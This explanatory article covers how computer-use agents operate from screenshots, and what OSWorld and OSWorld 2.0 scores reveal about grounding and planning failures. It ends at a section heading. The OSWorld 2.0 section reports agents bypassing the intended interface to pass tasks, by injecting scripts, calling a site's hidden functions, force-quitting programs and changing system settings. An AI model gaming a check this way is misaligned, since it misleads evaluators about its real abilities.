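# Reasoning and Visual Grounding as Limits on Computer-Use Agents

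## How an agent operates a computer from screenshots

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates ordinary software through its graphical interface, the windows, menus and buttons that people use. A separate program takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, which replies with an action, such as clicking a certain point or typing some text. The program carries out the action, then sends a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats. Because the agent works from the same screen as a person and uses the same mouse and keyboard actions, it needs no special connection to the software. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer models that work this way, and researchers have trained many smaller ones. Common uses include data entry and website testing.

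An agent can fail because it misses the right spot on the screen, chooses a bad next action, or loses its place in the task. It can also fail because the interface hides something it needs. These causes are easy to confuse because they all leave the task unfinished.

### One pass of the loop

The program around the model, which developers call the harness, supplies the screenshots, executes the actions, and limits how many steps the agent may take and how much history it keeps. A step is one turn of the loop, in which the agent observes and then acts.

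The harness captures the screen and often has to shrink the screenshot before the model can process it. Anthropic's developer guide *Coordinates and bounding boxes* limits images for Claude models on the standard tier to 1,568 pixels on each side and 1,568 patches in total. A patch is a square of 28 by 28 pixels that the model processes as one unit of visual input, much as it processes a word or part of a word in text. Under these limits, a screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels shrinks to 1456 by 819, or 52 columns and 30 rows of patches. Models on the high-resolution tier allow 4,784 patches and accept the same screenshot at full size. OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and its GPT-6 Astra model accepts up to 30,000 of them per image, well above the 2,040 this screenshot needs. Shrinking is mostly a problem for older models and very large screens.

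When a screenshot is downscaled, it loses detail. At 1456 by 819, one patch covers about 37 by 37 pixels of the real screen. A spreadsheet row is often around 20 pixels high, so a single patch can hold most of two rows, and the model still has to click the right one. In a more extreme example from Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026), a 16-pixel checkbox on a 3840 by 2160 screen shrinks to roughly 5 pixels when the harness sends the image at 1280 by 720. To address this, Anthropic's tool has a zoom action that returns one region of the screen at full resolution.

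The model receives the screenshot, the user's instruction and some record of earlier steps, then writes some reasoning and an action. In *Fara-1.5* (2026), a family of small browser agents, the model writes a passage at each step about the current state and what to do next, then emits a single action. Google's *Computer use*, the developer guide for its Gemini models, describes a short "intent" text that comes with every action, such as a note that the click on the search box is for typing a destination. Researchers rely heavily on such text because it is often the only evidence of what a model meant to click when it clicked the wrong place.

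Next the harness performs the click, waits briefly and takes a new screenshot. Google's sample code waits one second, and Anthropic's *Computer use tool* reference page suggests half a second. Applications take time to respond, and a screenshot taken too early shows the old screen. The model then reasons from an outdated screen and may click again on a button that already worked.

The loop ends when the model's reply contains no action or when the number of steps reaches the harness's limit. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) allows 50 steps per task on OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks.

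Many systems now send several actions in one step. In an example from OpenAI, a single call clicks a search field and types "penguin" into it. This saves round trips, but the model gets no screenshot between the click and the typing. Anthropic tells developers to stop such a batch at the first action that fails. That rule stops the batch after a click outside the screen, but not after a click on the wrong button, because that click executes without an error. The text then goes wherever the keyboard focus is.

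The harness also controls how much history the model sees. Each screenshot takes up roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, the units that measure a model's input, and by Anthropic's estimate a 200,000-token memory fills up in well under 100 screenshots. Kang and colleagues keep a limited number of recent screenshots, replace older ones with a fixed text marker, and retain a compact list of every action. Because the list doesn't record what was on the screen, an invoice number from thirty steps back is lost unless the model wrote it down. For its newest models, Anthropic advises against cutting old screenshots and recommends using smaller images and summarizing the history instead.

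### Actions and coordinates

The vocabulary of actions is small. OpenAI's tool has nine, Anthropic's has seventeen, and the core is the same everywhere.

| Action | What the model supplies | Point on the screen? |
|---|---|---|
| Click, double-click | A position | Yes |
| Drag | A start and an end position | Yes, two |
| Scroll | A direction and distance, often a position | Usually |
| Type | The text | No, it goes to the field with keyboard focus |
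| Hotkey | A key combination such as Ctrl+S | No |
| Wait | A number of seconds | No |

Only some of these actions require the model to locate something on the screen. *GTA1* (Savarese, Xiong and Li, 2025), an agent design from Salesforce, sends clicks through a separate stage that locates the target but executes key presses directly. Keyboard shortcuts therefore avoid locating a target, the hardest part of seeing the screen, and Anthropic recommends them for awkward controls such as dropdowns and scrollbars. A drag is more demanding than a click because both its start and end points have to be right.

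Some models, including Claude, give positions in pixels of the image they received, and the harness has to convert them to screen pixels. Suppose a 1920 by 1080 screen is scaled down to a 1456 by 819 image, and the model clicks at (1000, 500). Each image pixel covers about 1.32 screen pixels (1920/1456), so the harness should click at (1319, 659). If it skips the conversion, it clicks at (1000, 500) on the screen, about 320 pixels too far left and 160 too high. The error grows with distance from the top-left corner, where both coordinate systems have their origin.

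Google's models use normalised coordinates, which don't depend on the size of the screen. Both x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and the harness computes

screen x = x / 1000 × screen width,

with the same formula for y and the height. An output of (450, 120) on a 1920 by 1080 screen gives 864 across and 129.6 down, which Google's sample code cuts to 129. One unit of the grid covers 1.92 pixels horizontally and 1.08 vertically. On a 3840 by 2160 screen it covers 3.84 by 2.16, so even the 16-pixel checkbox spans about four units across and seven down. The grid is coarse, but it is rarely the reason that a click misses.

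### The abilities behind a click

Five abilities come up again and again in explanations of why agents fail.

Grounding means turning a description of a target, such as "the Save button", into a location on the screen, which can be any point inside the target. In its simplest form, the agent predicts a single point on a fixed screenshot. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) treats this as a separate capability from completing a task, in which later decisions depend on the results of earlier ones. Multi-step visual grounding is harder because the agent has to keep finding the right place as windows open, menus unfold and contents move.

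Spatial reasoning is working out where things lie relative to one another. In one task from *GUI-Primitives* (2026), a diagnostic test, Claude Opus 4.7 was told to click the element above the "replace" button but clicked the button itself. The model located the word "replace" but failed to apply the relation "above".

Planning is deciding what to do next, given the goal and what has happened so far. State tracking is keeping a correct record of the constraints, the facts found and the work done. The two depend on each other, since an agent that plans well from a wrong record will choose actions that seem reasonable but are wrong.

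An agent checks the result of an action by looking at a new screenshot and judging whether the action had its intended effect. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking, and suggests prompting it to take a screenshot and evaluate the outcome after every step.

### Two ways to click the wrong place

An agent can click the wrong element, or aim at the right one and miss. For near misses, Anthropic recommends letting the model zoom in and preserving more detail when shrinking screenshots. For clicks on the wrong element, it recommends a more specific description, such as "the blue Submit button in the bottom-right", or smaller steps. *ConClick* (2026) further divides clicks on wrong elements by whether the element is near the target or far from it.

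Where a click lands often doesn't show whether the model chose the wrong target or chose the right one and gave the wrong coordinates. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) describes a case in which the model was told to click "Notifications". Its reasoning correctly placed the item in the left sidebar, just below "Privacy and data", but its coordinates pointed somewhere else. In another case, the instruction asked for the link to the left of "Side effects", and the model named the correct link but clicked one on the right. Judging by the clicks alone, a reader would conclude that the model had chosen the wrong target in both cases.

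*Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026), a study of agent failures, counts a grounding error only when the model's reasoning identifies the correct visible target and the action then misses or fails to activate it. This rule is clear but narrow. If a model means to press "Export" when the task needs "Save As", it has made a planning error. If it means to press "Save As" but mistakes a similar icon for it, it has made a grounding error, though its reasoning may be too vague to prove it. Researchers separate the two kinds of error differently, which changes how much failure they attribute to grounding.

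Clicks sometimes miss because of image resizing rather than a model error. In *GUI-Primitives*, a click by OpenAI's GPT-5 on a 4K screenshot landed far from its target because the coordinates referred to a shrunken copy of the image. When the test harness resized the screenshot itself and scaled the coordinates back to the original size, the click landed close to the target.

### One model or two

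The simplest agent is a single model. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes it as taking the instruction, the current screenshot and a history of earlier actions and screenshots, and producing the next action directly. Researchers call a model trained end to end for this a native agent.

The alternative splits the work between a planner and a grounding model. The planner, usually a strong general model, writes an instruction such as "click the blue button". The grounding model, often much smaller, turns that instruction and the screenshot into coordinates. Savarese and colleagues add a selection stage, in which the planner proposes several actions at each step and a judge model picks one. They do this because many actions in real software are irreversible, so an agent can't try out a whole sequence and then undo it. *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning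 with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026), which trains an agent on iPhone apps, gives the planner its earlier plans and reasoning, along with what remained of the last plan. The grounding model gets the plan for the current step. The split is justified on the grounds that planning and grounding are fundamentally different problems and separate models do best at each.

When separate models handle planning and grounding, the grounding model depends on the planner's instruction. If the instruction is "click Save" and two Save buttons are visible, the grounding model has no good way to choose between them. But the split also makes failures easier to study, because an experimenter can replace one model and keep the other, which isn't possible when a single model does both.

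Some recent agents do part of a task by writing code. According to *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), the CoAct-1 agent hands each piece of work either to a model that clicks or to one that writes and runs scripts. OpenAI now recommends that GPT-6 Astra operate interfaces by writing code rather than by returning structured clicks one at a time. A script can repeat an action or branch on a condition within one step, and it may never need to locate a button.

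### The accessibility tree

An agent can also observe a program through the accessibility tree, a structured description that operating systems keep of many interfaces for screen readers and other assistive technology. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026), which describes a tool layer for desktop agents, lists what an entry typically contains: a role such as button or text field, a name, a state such as enabled or selected, a place in the hierarchy, a position on the screen, and the actions the element supports. In the paper's example, a screenshot shows the word "Send", but usually not whether it belongs to a working button. The tree can show whether it does, and when the button supports a native press action, the harness can trigger it without coordinates. Web agents have a similar resource in the document object model, the browser's structured representation of a page.

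The accessibility tree is often incomplete. Drawing canvases, remote desktops, video timelines and image-only buttons may expose little or nothing, and the entries that do exist can be out of date or misleading. A large application can also expose thousands of entries, most of them irrelevant to the task. Liu and colleagues therefore use the tree where it is good, then text recognition, and the bare screenshot last. Screenshots can also be incomplete. Anthropic describes dropdown menus that the operating system draws outside the browser's picture, so an agent seems to fail at choosing an option that was missing from its screenshot.

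### Sorting a column and saving a copy

A short task shows how the abilities work together. A user has a spreadsheet with columns for date, supplier and amount, and asks the agent to sort it by amount, largest first, and save a copy as "ledger-sorted".

1. The agent clicks a cell in the amount column. Grounding is under strain here, with rows 20 pixels high. So is spatial reasoning, because most cells carry no label and the target is "a cell below the word Amount".
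2. It opens the sort dialog from the Data menu. Planning can fail: if the agent has selected only the amount column, the program may sort that column alone, and every amount then sits beside the wrong supplier.
3. It chooses "Amount" and "Descending" and presses OK. The dialog now covers part of the sheet, and the list of columns appears only after a click. A batch of clicks planned from the previous screenshot would be blind, which makes this a test of multi-step visual grounding.
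4. It checks the result. If the program has stored the amounts as text, 900 will come out above 1,200. An agent that merely notices that the order has changed will move on.
5. It saves a copy. Ctrl+S would overwrite the original. Here state tracking matters, since the word "copy" appeared only in the instruction, several steps earlier.
6. It types the new name. Google's sample code clears the field before typing, while Anthropic's type action enters text at the current keyboard focus. The same decision by the model can give "ledger-sorted" under one harness and "ledgerledger-sorted" under another.
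7. It confirms that the file exists. A last dialog may ask which format to keep, and an agent that stops there reports a success that hasn't happened.

### What counts as a bottleneck

An agent could miss the cell three times at the start of this task and still finish, because each miss shows up in the next screenshot and wastes only one step. But pressing Ctrl+S once would overwrite the original file and fail the task. Better grounding would not prevent that failure, even though most of the errors would be grounding errors.

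The bottleneck is the stage whose improvement, with the others held fixed, would raise task success most. This may not be the stage with the most errors, and it depends on the conditions of the task as well as the model. For example, if an agent is limited to ten steps, three wasted clicks may leave it too few to finish, making grounding the bottleneck. The most direct way to find the bottleneck is an oracle experiment, in which researchers give the agent the correct answer for one stage, such as the coordinates for every click, and measure how many more tasks it completes.

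## What scores on short desktop and web tasks show

Most of the evidence about computer-use agents comes from end-to-end benchmarks, in which an agent attempts a whole task and a script checks whether it succeeded. On the best-known set of short desktop tasks, the top score rose from 12% in 2024 to about 86% in 2026. These scores only partly support the conclusion that agents can now see and click reliably and that any remaining failures come from planning.

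### How OSWorld works

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has 369 tasks for real applications on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. The applications include the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office programs, the GIMP image editor and the VS Code editor. They run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that testers can reset to a saved state. Of the tasks, 268 use one application and 101 use several.

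Each task comes with an instruction, a configuration file and a checking script. The harness uses the configuration file to download documents, open programs and arrange windows, so the agent often starts in the middle of someone's work. When the agent stops, the script inspects the state of the machine. For a task about deleting Amazon's cookies, for example, it reads the browser's cookie data. Any route to the right final state counts. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, usually because the application lacks the required feature, and the agent passes those by declaring failure.

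Most of the tasks are short. Computer science students who had not seen them before took a median of 112 seconds per task and completed 72.36% of them. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the benchmark, cites a count of the minimum number of actions (clicks, text entries and key commands) each task requires. The median is six, but about 12% of the tasks need more than 20 actions and 5% need more than 50.

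### What the 2024 agents got wrong

The best agent in 2024, GPT-4, completed 12.24% of the tasks using a text version of the accessibility tree and no screenshots. Among agents that had only screenshots, Google's Gemini Pro Vision did best at 5.80%, and GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, reached 5.26%. A program that declared every task impossible would have scored 8.1%.

Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed runs and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. Agents often wrote a sensible plan in their code comments and then clicked the wrong coordinates. Some kept clicking until they reached the 15-step limit. Others opened a pop-up or an unrelated program by accident and could not get back. Agents also didn't know the software well. One that had to reduce the brightness of an image in GIMP tried menus at random until it ran out of steps. The team concluded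 that agents mainly lacked grounding and knowledge of how programs work.

The 75% figure is the share of failed runs that contained a misclick. It doesn't show that misclicks caused those failures, and the team gives no matching figure for successful runs. Their comparison of inputs suggests that grounding was only part of the problem. The accessibility tree lists positions as numbers, so an agent that has it rarely needs to find a target by eye. Adding the tree to GPT-4V's screenshots raised its success rate from 5.26% to 12.17%, and 88% of the tasks still failed. The tree is often incomplete, though, so perfect grounding might have helped more.

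Agents also struggled with window layout even when they didn't have to supply coordinates. In the Set-of-Mark setup, the harness draws a numbered box around each element and the agent picks a number. The team chose 28 tasks on which agents succeeded about half the time in this setup, then moved the windows, shrank them, or covered the screen with unrelated programs. The success rate fell by 60 to 80%. The agents could sometimes switch windows but failed to maximise one, which is a gap in operational knowledge more than in grounding.

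### From 12% to 86%

In July 2025 the OSWorld team released a corrected version of the benchmark, OSWorld-Verified, after working through more than 300 reported problems. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes the changes, which were mostly to the checking scripts. The maintainers also began running other developers' agents themselves under common settings. The table shows how the highest scores changed. The first row is from the original paper, and the rest are from the maintainers' results, as reproduced in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

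| Date | System | Success rate | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 with the accessibility tree | 12.2% | 15 |
| Mid-2025 | CoAct-1, which mixes clicking and scripts | 60.8% | 150 |
| October 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5, choosing among ten attempts | 69.9% | 100 |
| December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, choosing among ten attempts | 72.6% | 100 |
| April 2026 | Holo3, a model trained specifically for computer use | 80.4% | 100 |
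| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 100 |

The laboratories' own figures are similar. In June 2026, the trade publication R&D World (2026) listed 85.0% for Claude Fable 5, 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The tracking site Steel.dev ranked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max first at 86.1% on 30 September. One agent that can also run code reached 90.2% in the maintainers' July results. Some laboratories have since moved to harder tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports results on OSWorld 2.0, a separate benchmark of much longer tasks, but not on OSWorld-Verified.

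Agents passed the human score of 72.36% in December 2025, but the comparison favors the agents. The students who set the human score were new to the tasks and to some of the programs, and nobody scored them again after the maintainers fixed faulty tasks that may have caused some of their failures. Still, the result shows that agents now complete simple desktop tasks more often than a capable newcomer did on the uncorrected version.

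### Web tasks

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built the two best-known early tests of web agents. WebArena (2023) has 812 tasks on working copies of websites, including an online shop, a discussion forum and a code-hosting site. Because the researchers host the copies, the pages don't change between tests. VisualWebArena (2024) has 910 tasks that depend on pictures, such as finding a product that matches a photograph.

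Web tasks of this kind are easier for people than desktop tasks. Xie and colleagues' student testers completed 88% of 100 WebArena tasks, with a median time of 35 seconds. Among early agents, the best GPT-4 agent in the original WebArena study completed about 14% of the tasks, and the best agent in the VisualWebArena study completed about 16%.

These scores are weak evidence of whether a model can click the right point. The GPT-4 agent in WebArena read the page as text and chose elements by ID number. The best VisualWebArena agent chose from numbered boxes drawn on the screenshot. Neither had to produce coordinates, so their failures came mostly from other stages. WebArena reports that its GPT-4 agent wrongly declared more than half of the feasible tasks impossible. The prompt had told the agent to stop if it judged a task impossible, and it did better without that instruction.

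Scores on web tasks have also risen. According to the software company Vellum, Miguel Gonzalez of Browserbase, which runs browsers for agents, reported in May 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84% on Online-Mind2Web, a test on live websites. Agents still do badly on a newer test, AutomationBench, from the automation company Zapier. It places an agent in a simulated company that uses 47 web applications, including a customer database and Slack. The agent has to find the right functions, make dozens of interdependent calls and follow layered company policies, and it passes only if every check succeeds. Claude Opus 5 led with 26.0%, while Claude Fable 5 scored 17.4%.

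Agents in AutomationBench work through the applications' programming interfaces instead of a screen, so they can't fail by misreading a screenshot or missing a button. Their low scores come from trouble finding the right functions, planning, tracking state and following rules. Graphical versions of the same work would therefore still be hard with perfect grounding, though the scores don't show how much grounding matters in them. In the maintainers' runs of OSWorld-Verified, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% and Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4%, the reverse of their order on AutomationBench. This makes success on short desktop tasks a weak guide to how well an agent handles long, rule-bound work.

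### How much of OSWorld needs the screen

An agent can pass many OSWorld tasks with very little clicking. One Epoch AI reviewer sorted every task by hand, and another checked a random sample. They found that an agent could complete about 15% of the tasks using only a terminal, the text window for typing commands. One such task is to force a frozen program to quit from the command line. In another 30%, an agent could replace much of the intended clicking with terminal commands and Python scripts. For example, one task is to fill every blank cell in a spreadsheet range with the value above it. A person would do this in LibreOffice, but a short script can edit the file directly.

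Agents without a separate tool for running code can do this too, because they can open a terminal on the desktop and type into it. The reviewers saw Claude Sonnet 4 install two Python spreadsheet packages during a task about collecting contact details into a table. So a result that the leaderboard lists as having no code channel may still include tasks the agent solved with scripts.

Even so, scripts can't account for all of the rise. If an agent scores 86% and passes all of the 45% of tasks that need little or no graphical work, its other 41 points must come from the 55% that depend on the interface, which means it passes about three quarters of those. The best screenshot-only agent in 2024 passed less than 6% of the whole set. Grounding on short tasks must have improved a great deal, along with planning and knowledge of the software.

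An agent could pass most short tasks while still being poor at clicking, provided its misses did no damage, so the scores don't show that grounding is now reliable. A typical task needs six actions, and the agent has up to 100 steps. If an agent hit its target 70% of the time and each miss used one step, six successful clicks would take about 8.6 steps on average.

### Faulty tasks

The agent does not cause all failures. Before the 2025 corrections, websites blocked agents with tests designed to keep out bots, and one site removed the export button that a task depended on. Some tasks began in the wrong state. In one, the harness pressed the down key eight times to move the cursor to the ninth line of a document, which failed if LibreOffice was still loading. Checks could also reject correct work. XLANG Lab had marked a task about customising the background in VS Code as impossible, but some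 models found an extension that did it.

After the corrections, Epoch AI still found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, a rate it considers normal for AI benchmarks. About 10% of the tasks, possibly including some of the same ones, rely on live data from the internet and can become harder or impossible as websites change. In one faulty task, the instruction is to find rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the checking script also requires a pickup and return time of noon. Other checks are too lenient. When the instruction is to "zoom out a little bit," the script accepts any reduction, even to 10%, which makes the spreadsheet unreadable.

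Ambiguous instructions also cause failures, because an agent that misinterprets the task can carry out its plan perfectly and still fail. In one task the agent has to "align" text boxes on several slides, and the reviewers disagreed about whether this meant moving the boxes or the text inside them. They were surprised at how often working out the intended meaning was the hardest part of a task.

These errors matter more as scores rise. On the *OSWorld* project page, the maintainers let testers leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, so most testers now use the other 361. An agent that scores 86% fails about 50 of these, while a 10% error rate implies that about 36 are faulty. Agents can still pass some faulty tasks, so subtracting 36 from 50 doesn't give the number of failures that are the agent's fault. But a sizeable share of the failures may come from the benchmark itself, and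 the gap between 86% and 100% overstates how much agents still have to learn on these tasks.

### The same model under different harnesses

The harness can change a score by as much as a new model does. In the maintainers' 2025 runs, OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model with no special training for computer use, scored 9.1% with a limit of 15 steps and 23.0% with 100. With the same 100-step limit, it scored 56.0% inside Agent S2.5, a framework that organises the work around the model, and 51.0% when paired with Jedi, a small grounding model. The gain of about 30 points suggests that o3 often chose the right action but could not carry it out accurately. But frameworks also change the prompts and the handling of history, so the scores alone can't show how much of the gain came from better clicking.

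Step limits also affect the scores of models that are good at computer use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Most of these tasks need fewer than ten actions, so the model probably used the extra steps to look around, wait and recover from mistakes. The original limit of 15 steps left little room for mistakes, which is one reason to be careful when comparing the 2024 scores with later ones.

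Anthropic found that its harness had been limiting its models' performance. It fixed a bug in the zoom tool that affected batches of actions, and raised the limit on what the model could write in one turn from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. Claude Mythos Preview's score then rose from 79.6% to 85.4%, according to Steel.dev. That is about 21 more tasks. The zoom fix helps the model see, while the higher limit gives it more room to reason. Anthropic published only the combined effect, so it is unclear which change helped more.

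Small gaps between models therefore mean little. Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 1.6 points in June 2026, less than a third of the gain from Anthropic's changes to its harness. Scores also vary between runs of the same agent and model. Ten runs of Agent S3 with GPT-5 had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and many leaderboard entries come from a single run.

### Why a failure doesn't show its cause

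A checking script tests only the final state, so a misclick, a wrong menu and a forgotten instruction all score zero. An agent that correctly books a car for ten in the morning also scores zero if the script is written to accept only noon.

A pass can also hide mistakes. In 2024 some agents gave up very readily, which earned them credit on impossible tasks whether or not they understood why the tasks were impossible. In another case, an agent was supposed to use GIMP to cut a clip from a video but ran a command-line program instead. A script that checks only the finished clip would not detect this.

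Xie and colleagues learned about the misclicks only by going through failed runs. Claude Fable 5's score of 86% would be the same whether grounding errors caused five of its roughly 50 failures or 45.

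## What scores on long workflows show

On desktop tasks that take a person about two minutes, the best agents now fail roughly one time in seven. In June 2026, when researchers first tested agents on workflows that take a person an hour or two, the best one failed about four times in five. Long workflows can also reveal more about why agents fail, because the benchmark gives credit for each part of a task and the researchers read many of the runs. They concluded that agents operate the interface well enough and fail mainly by losing track of the task. Their data include many cases where agents lost track of a constraint, but also more visual errors than that conclusion suggests.

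### How OSWorld 2.0 works

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from the laboratory that built the original OSWorld, tests agents on 108 longer workflows. A skilled person needs a median of 1.6 hours to complete one, about 48 times as long as a task in the original, and 69.6% take more than an hour. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 on the original. A tool call is a single request to the harness, such as a click or typing some text, and one step can contain several. In the main results, agents could take up to 500 steps per task.

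The workflows include filling in visa forms, processing purchase orders, editing video and modelling mechanical parts. Many run on 31 websites that the team hosts itself, including imitations of Gmail, Slack and Chase's online banking, so the pages don't change between tests. Two features are new. Emails or chat messages can arrive while the agent is working and change what it should do. The agent can also question a simulated user, played by a language model given only a fixed set of facts about the task.

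When the agent stops, a script compares the machine's final state with a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task. The partial score is the average share of checkpoint credit earned. The binary score counts only tasks where the agent met every checkpoint, so an agent that meets 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints gets about 96% partial credit and no binary credit. An agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each checkpoint would fully complete only about a quarter of 27-checkpoint tasks. A language model judges some checkpoints, such as whether an edited image looks right, and these account for 11.5% of the total score.

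### An expense claim in 493 steps

One task asks the agent to claim expenses for a trip to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and a talk at Stanford. The receipts are in the user's email, the charges are in a bank account, and the rules are in a guideline already open on the desktop. The agent has to file the claim in ExpenseFlow, an imitation of Oracle's expense software. Yuan and colleagues print the main steps of one run:

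1. By step 9 the agent has scrolled through the guideline to the account codes, such as 10120 for conference airfare.
2. From step 10 it goes through the mailbox. At step 102 it opens a receipt for four nights in Menlo Park, which lists the nightly rate, a service fee and taxes before the total of $2,353.99. Only the total is the right figure.
3. At step 139 it opens an old expense report to find the user's employee number and cost centre, which appear nowhere else.
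4. At step 249 it filters the bank transactions by travel and finds the two flights and two bookings.
5. At step 274 it runs a Python script that puts screenshots of the evidence into three Word documents.
6. At step 290 it starts filling in the form, and at step 492 it submits the claim.

The run scored 0.76. The agent gave the wrong location for a daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments.

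This run was hard because the agent read the account codes at step 9 and needed them some 280 steps later, not because any click was especially difficult. A 200,000-token context window can't hold 280 screenshots, so the agent could rely on the codes only if it wrote them down or reopened the guideline. The checkpoints can't show whether the agent forgot the location rule or misread it.

### The first results

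Yuan and colleagues ran each model at its highest level of reasoning. Some could send several actions per step and others only one.

| Model | Actions per step | Binary score | Partial score | Tool calls per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% | 482 | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% | 597 | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% | 150 | $26 |
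| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 | $76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | $36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One | 8.3% | 41.5% | 253 | $22 |

Three Chinese models, MiniMax M3, Kimi 2.6 and Qwen 3.7-Plus, finished between 2.8% and 4.6% of the tasks, with partial scores of about 22%.

The strong agents all earned about half the credit but finished few tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had almost the same partial score, but Opus finished about five more tasks when it could batch its actions. Each model was run only once, so a gap that small could be due to chance.

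Batching appears to help Opus 4.7 because it ran short of steps. According to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), when Opus 4.7 took one action per step, its partial score was 20.3% with a limit of 150 steps, 39.8% with 300 and 49.1% with 500. GPT-5.5, which always batches, scored 46.7% with 150 steps and 49.5% with both 300 and 500. Even with enough steps, GPT-5.5 earned only about half the credit.

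### Task length and reasoning effort

Two annotators estimated how long each task would take a skilled person, and Yuan and colleagues sorted the results by that estimate. The table gives binary scores.

| Estimated human time | Tasks | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 20.0% | 24.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
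| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row could be due to chance, because the row has only 17 tasks. Opus 4.7 finished 14% of the whole set, and an agent with a 14% chance of finishing each task would finish none of 17 about 8% of the time. The last two rows together are better evidence. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each finished one of about 38 tasks, where a constant success rate would have given about five.

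Scores fall as tasks get longer, but the decline doesn't show which weakness is responsible. A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake that it never repairs, and the score would fall in the same way whether the mistakes were missed clicks or forgotten instructions.

Yuan and colleagues also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model writes before it acts. GPT-5.5 levelled off at a binary score of about 14% after writing 37,000 tokens per task. Opus 4.7 reached 18.2% with about 150,000 tokens, and Opus 4.8 reached about 20.5% with 225,000. Beyond GPT-5.5's level, each further percentage point took roughly 30,000 more tokens. Because these figures come from different models, the effect of the extra tokens can't be separated from the differences between the models.

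With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed more checkpoints but did not finish more tasks. Steel.dev lists its partial score as 33.9% with medium reasoning and 41.5% with the maximum, while its binary score fell from 9.3% to 8.3%, a difference of one task.

### Ten kinds of difficulty

To find out why runs failed, Yuan and colleagues tagged every task with one or more of ten kinds of difficulty. The table gives the number of tasks and the partial scores for each tag. The last column averages the five models they scored this way: the two shown, plus Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.7-Plus and MiniMax M3.

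| Difficulty | What the task demands | Tasks | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming interaction | Acting on a screen that changes between screenshot and click | 6 | 36.1% | 57.8% | 21.0% |
| Dynamic environment | Revising the plan when new messages arrive | 10 | 45.1% | 46.2% | 29.5% |
| Tutorial following | Applying a guide, a video or earlier work | 22 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
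| Visual-spatial precision | Exact position, geometry, timing or alignment | 45 | 43.9% | 51.2% | 34.2% |
| Multimodal editing | Producing images, video, audio or 3D objects | 30 | 44.0% | 47.0% | 34.3% |
| Implicit-state inference | Finding a needed fact that the instruction leaves out | 43 | 50.4% | 47.3% | 36.6% |
| Proactive interaction | Noticing a gap and asking the user | 6 | 52.0% | 43.1% | 37.3% |
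| Multi-item state tracking | Keeping many rows or records correct | 43 | 52.5% | 50.6% | 38.6% |
| Conflict disambiguation | Deciding which of several conflicting sources to trust | 39 | 48.0% | 51.4% | 39.0% |
| Cross-source reasoning | Combining facts from several places | 46 | 52.9% | 52.4% | 40.5% |

A low score on tasks with a given tag doesn't mean that the tagged difficulty caused the failures. An agent may fail a tutorial task before it opens the tutorial. The team therefore went through the runs of Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3 and gave each run a label for each of its tags:

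- **Handled:** the agent reached the difficulty and dealt with it.
- **Blocked:** the agent reached the difficulty and failed because of it.
- **Untested:** the agent never reached it, failed for some other reason, or found a way around it.

In a visa task, for example, Opus 4.7 noticed that a bank certificate showed $12,000 when the programme required $18,000, and asked the user for a new one. The team labelled the run "handled" for proactive interaction, but it scored below full marks because of a formatting fault in the checking script.

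The untested label matters because agents often avoid the difficulty a task is meant to test. One task uses the small dinosaur game from the Chrome browser, which needs quick reactions to a moving picture. GPT-5.5 passed by injecting a script that read the game's pixels and sent the key presses. Under an ordinary score, that run would count as evidence that GPT-5.5 can follow a moving screen. In a hotel-booking task with a moving pop-up, GPT-5.5 found the website's internal functions in the page's code, called them directly and got full marks. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 bypassed the visible interface in a third of their 216 runs, including by force-quitting programs and changing system settings.

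These labels are better evidence than the scores, but they depend on judgement. A reader who labels a run blocked has decided that the agent would have done better without that one difficulty, and nobody reran the task to check.

### The case that agents lose track

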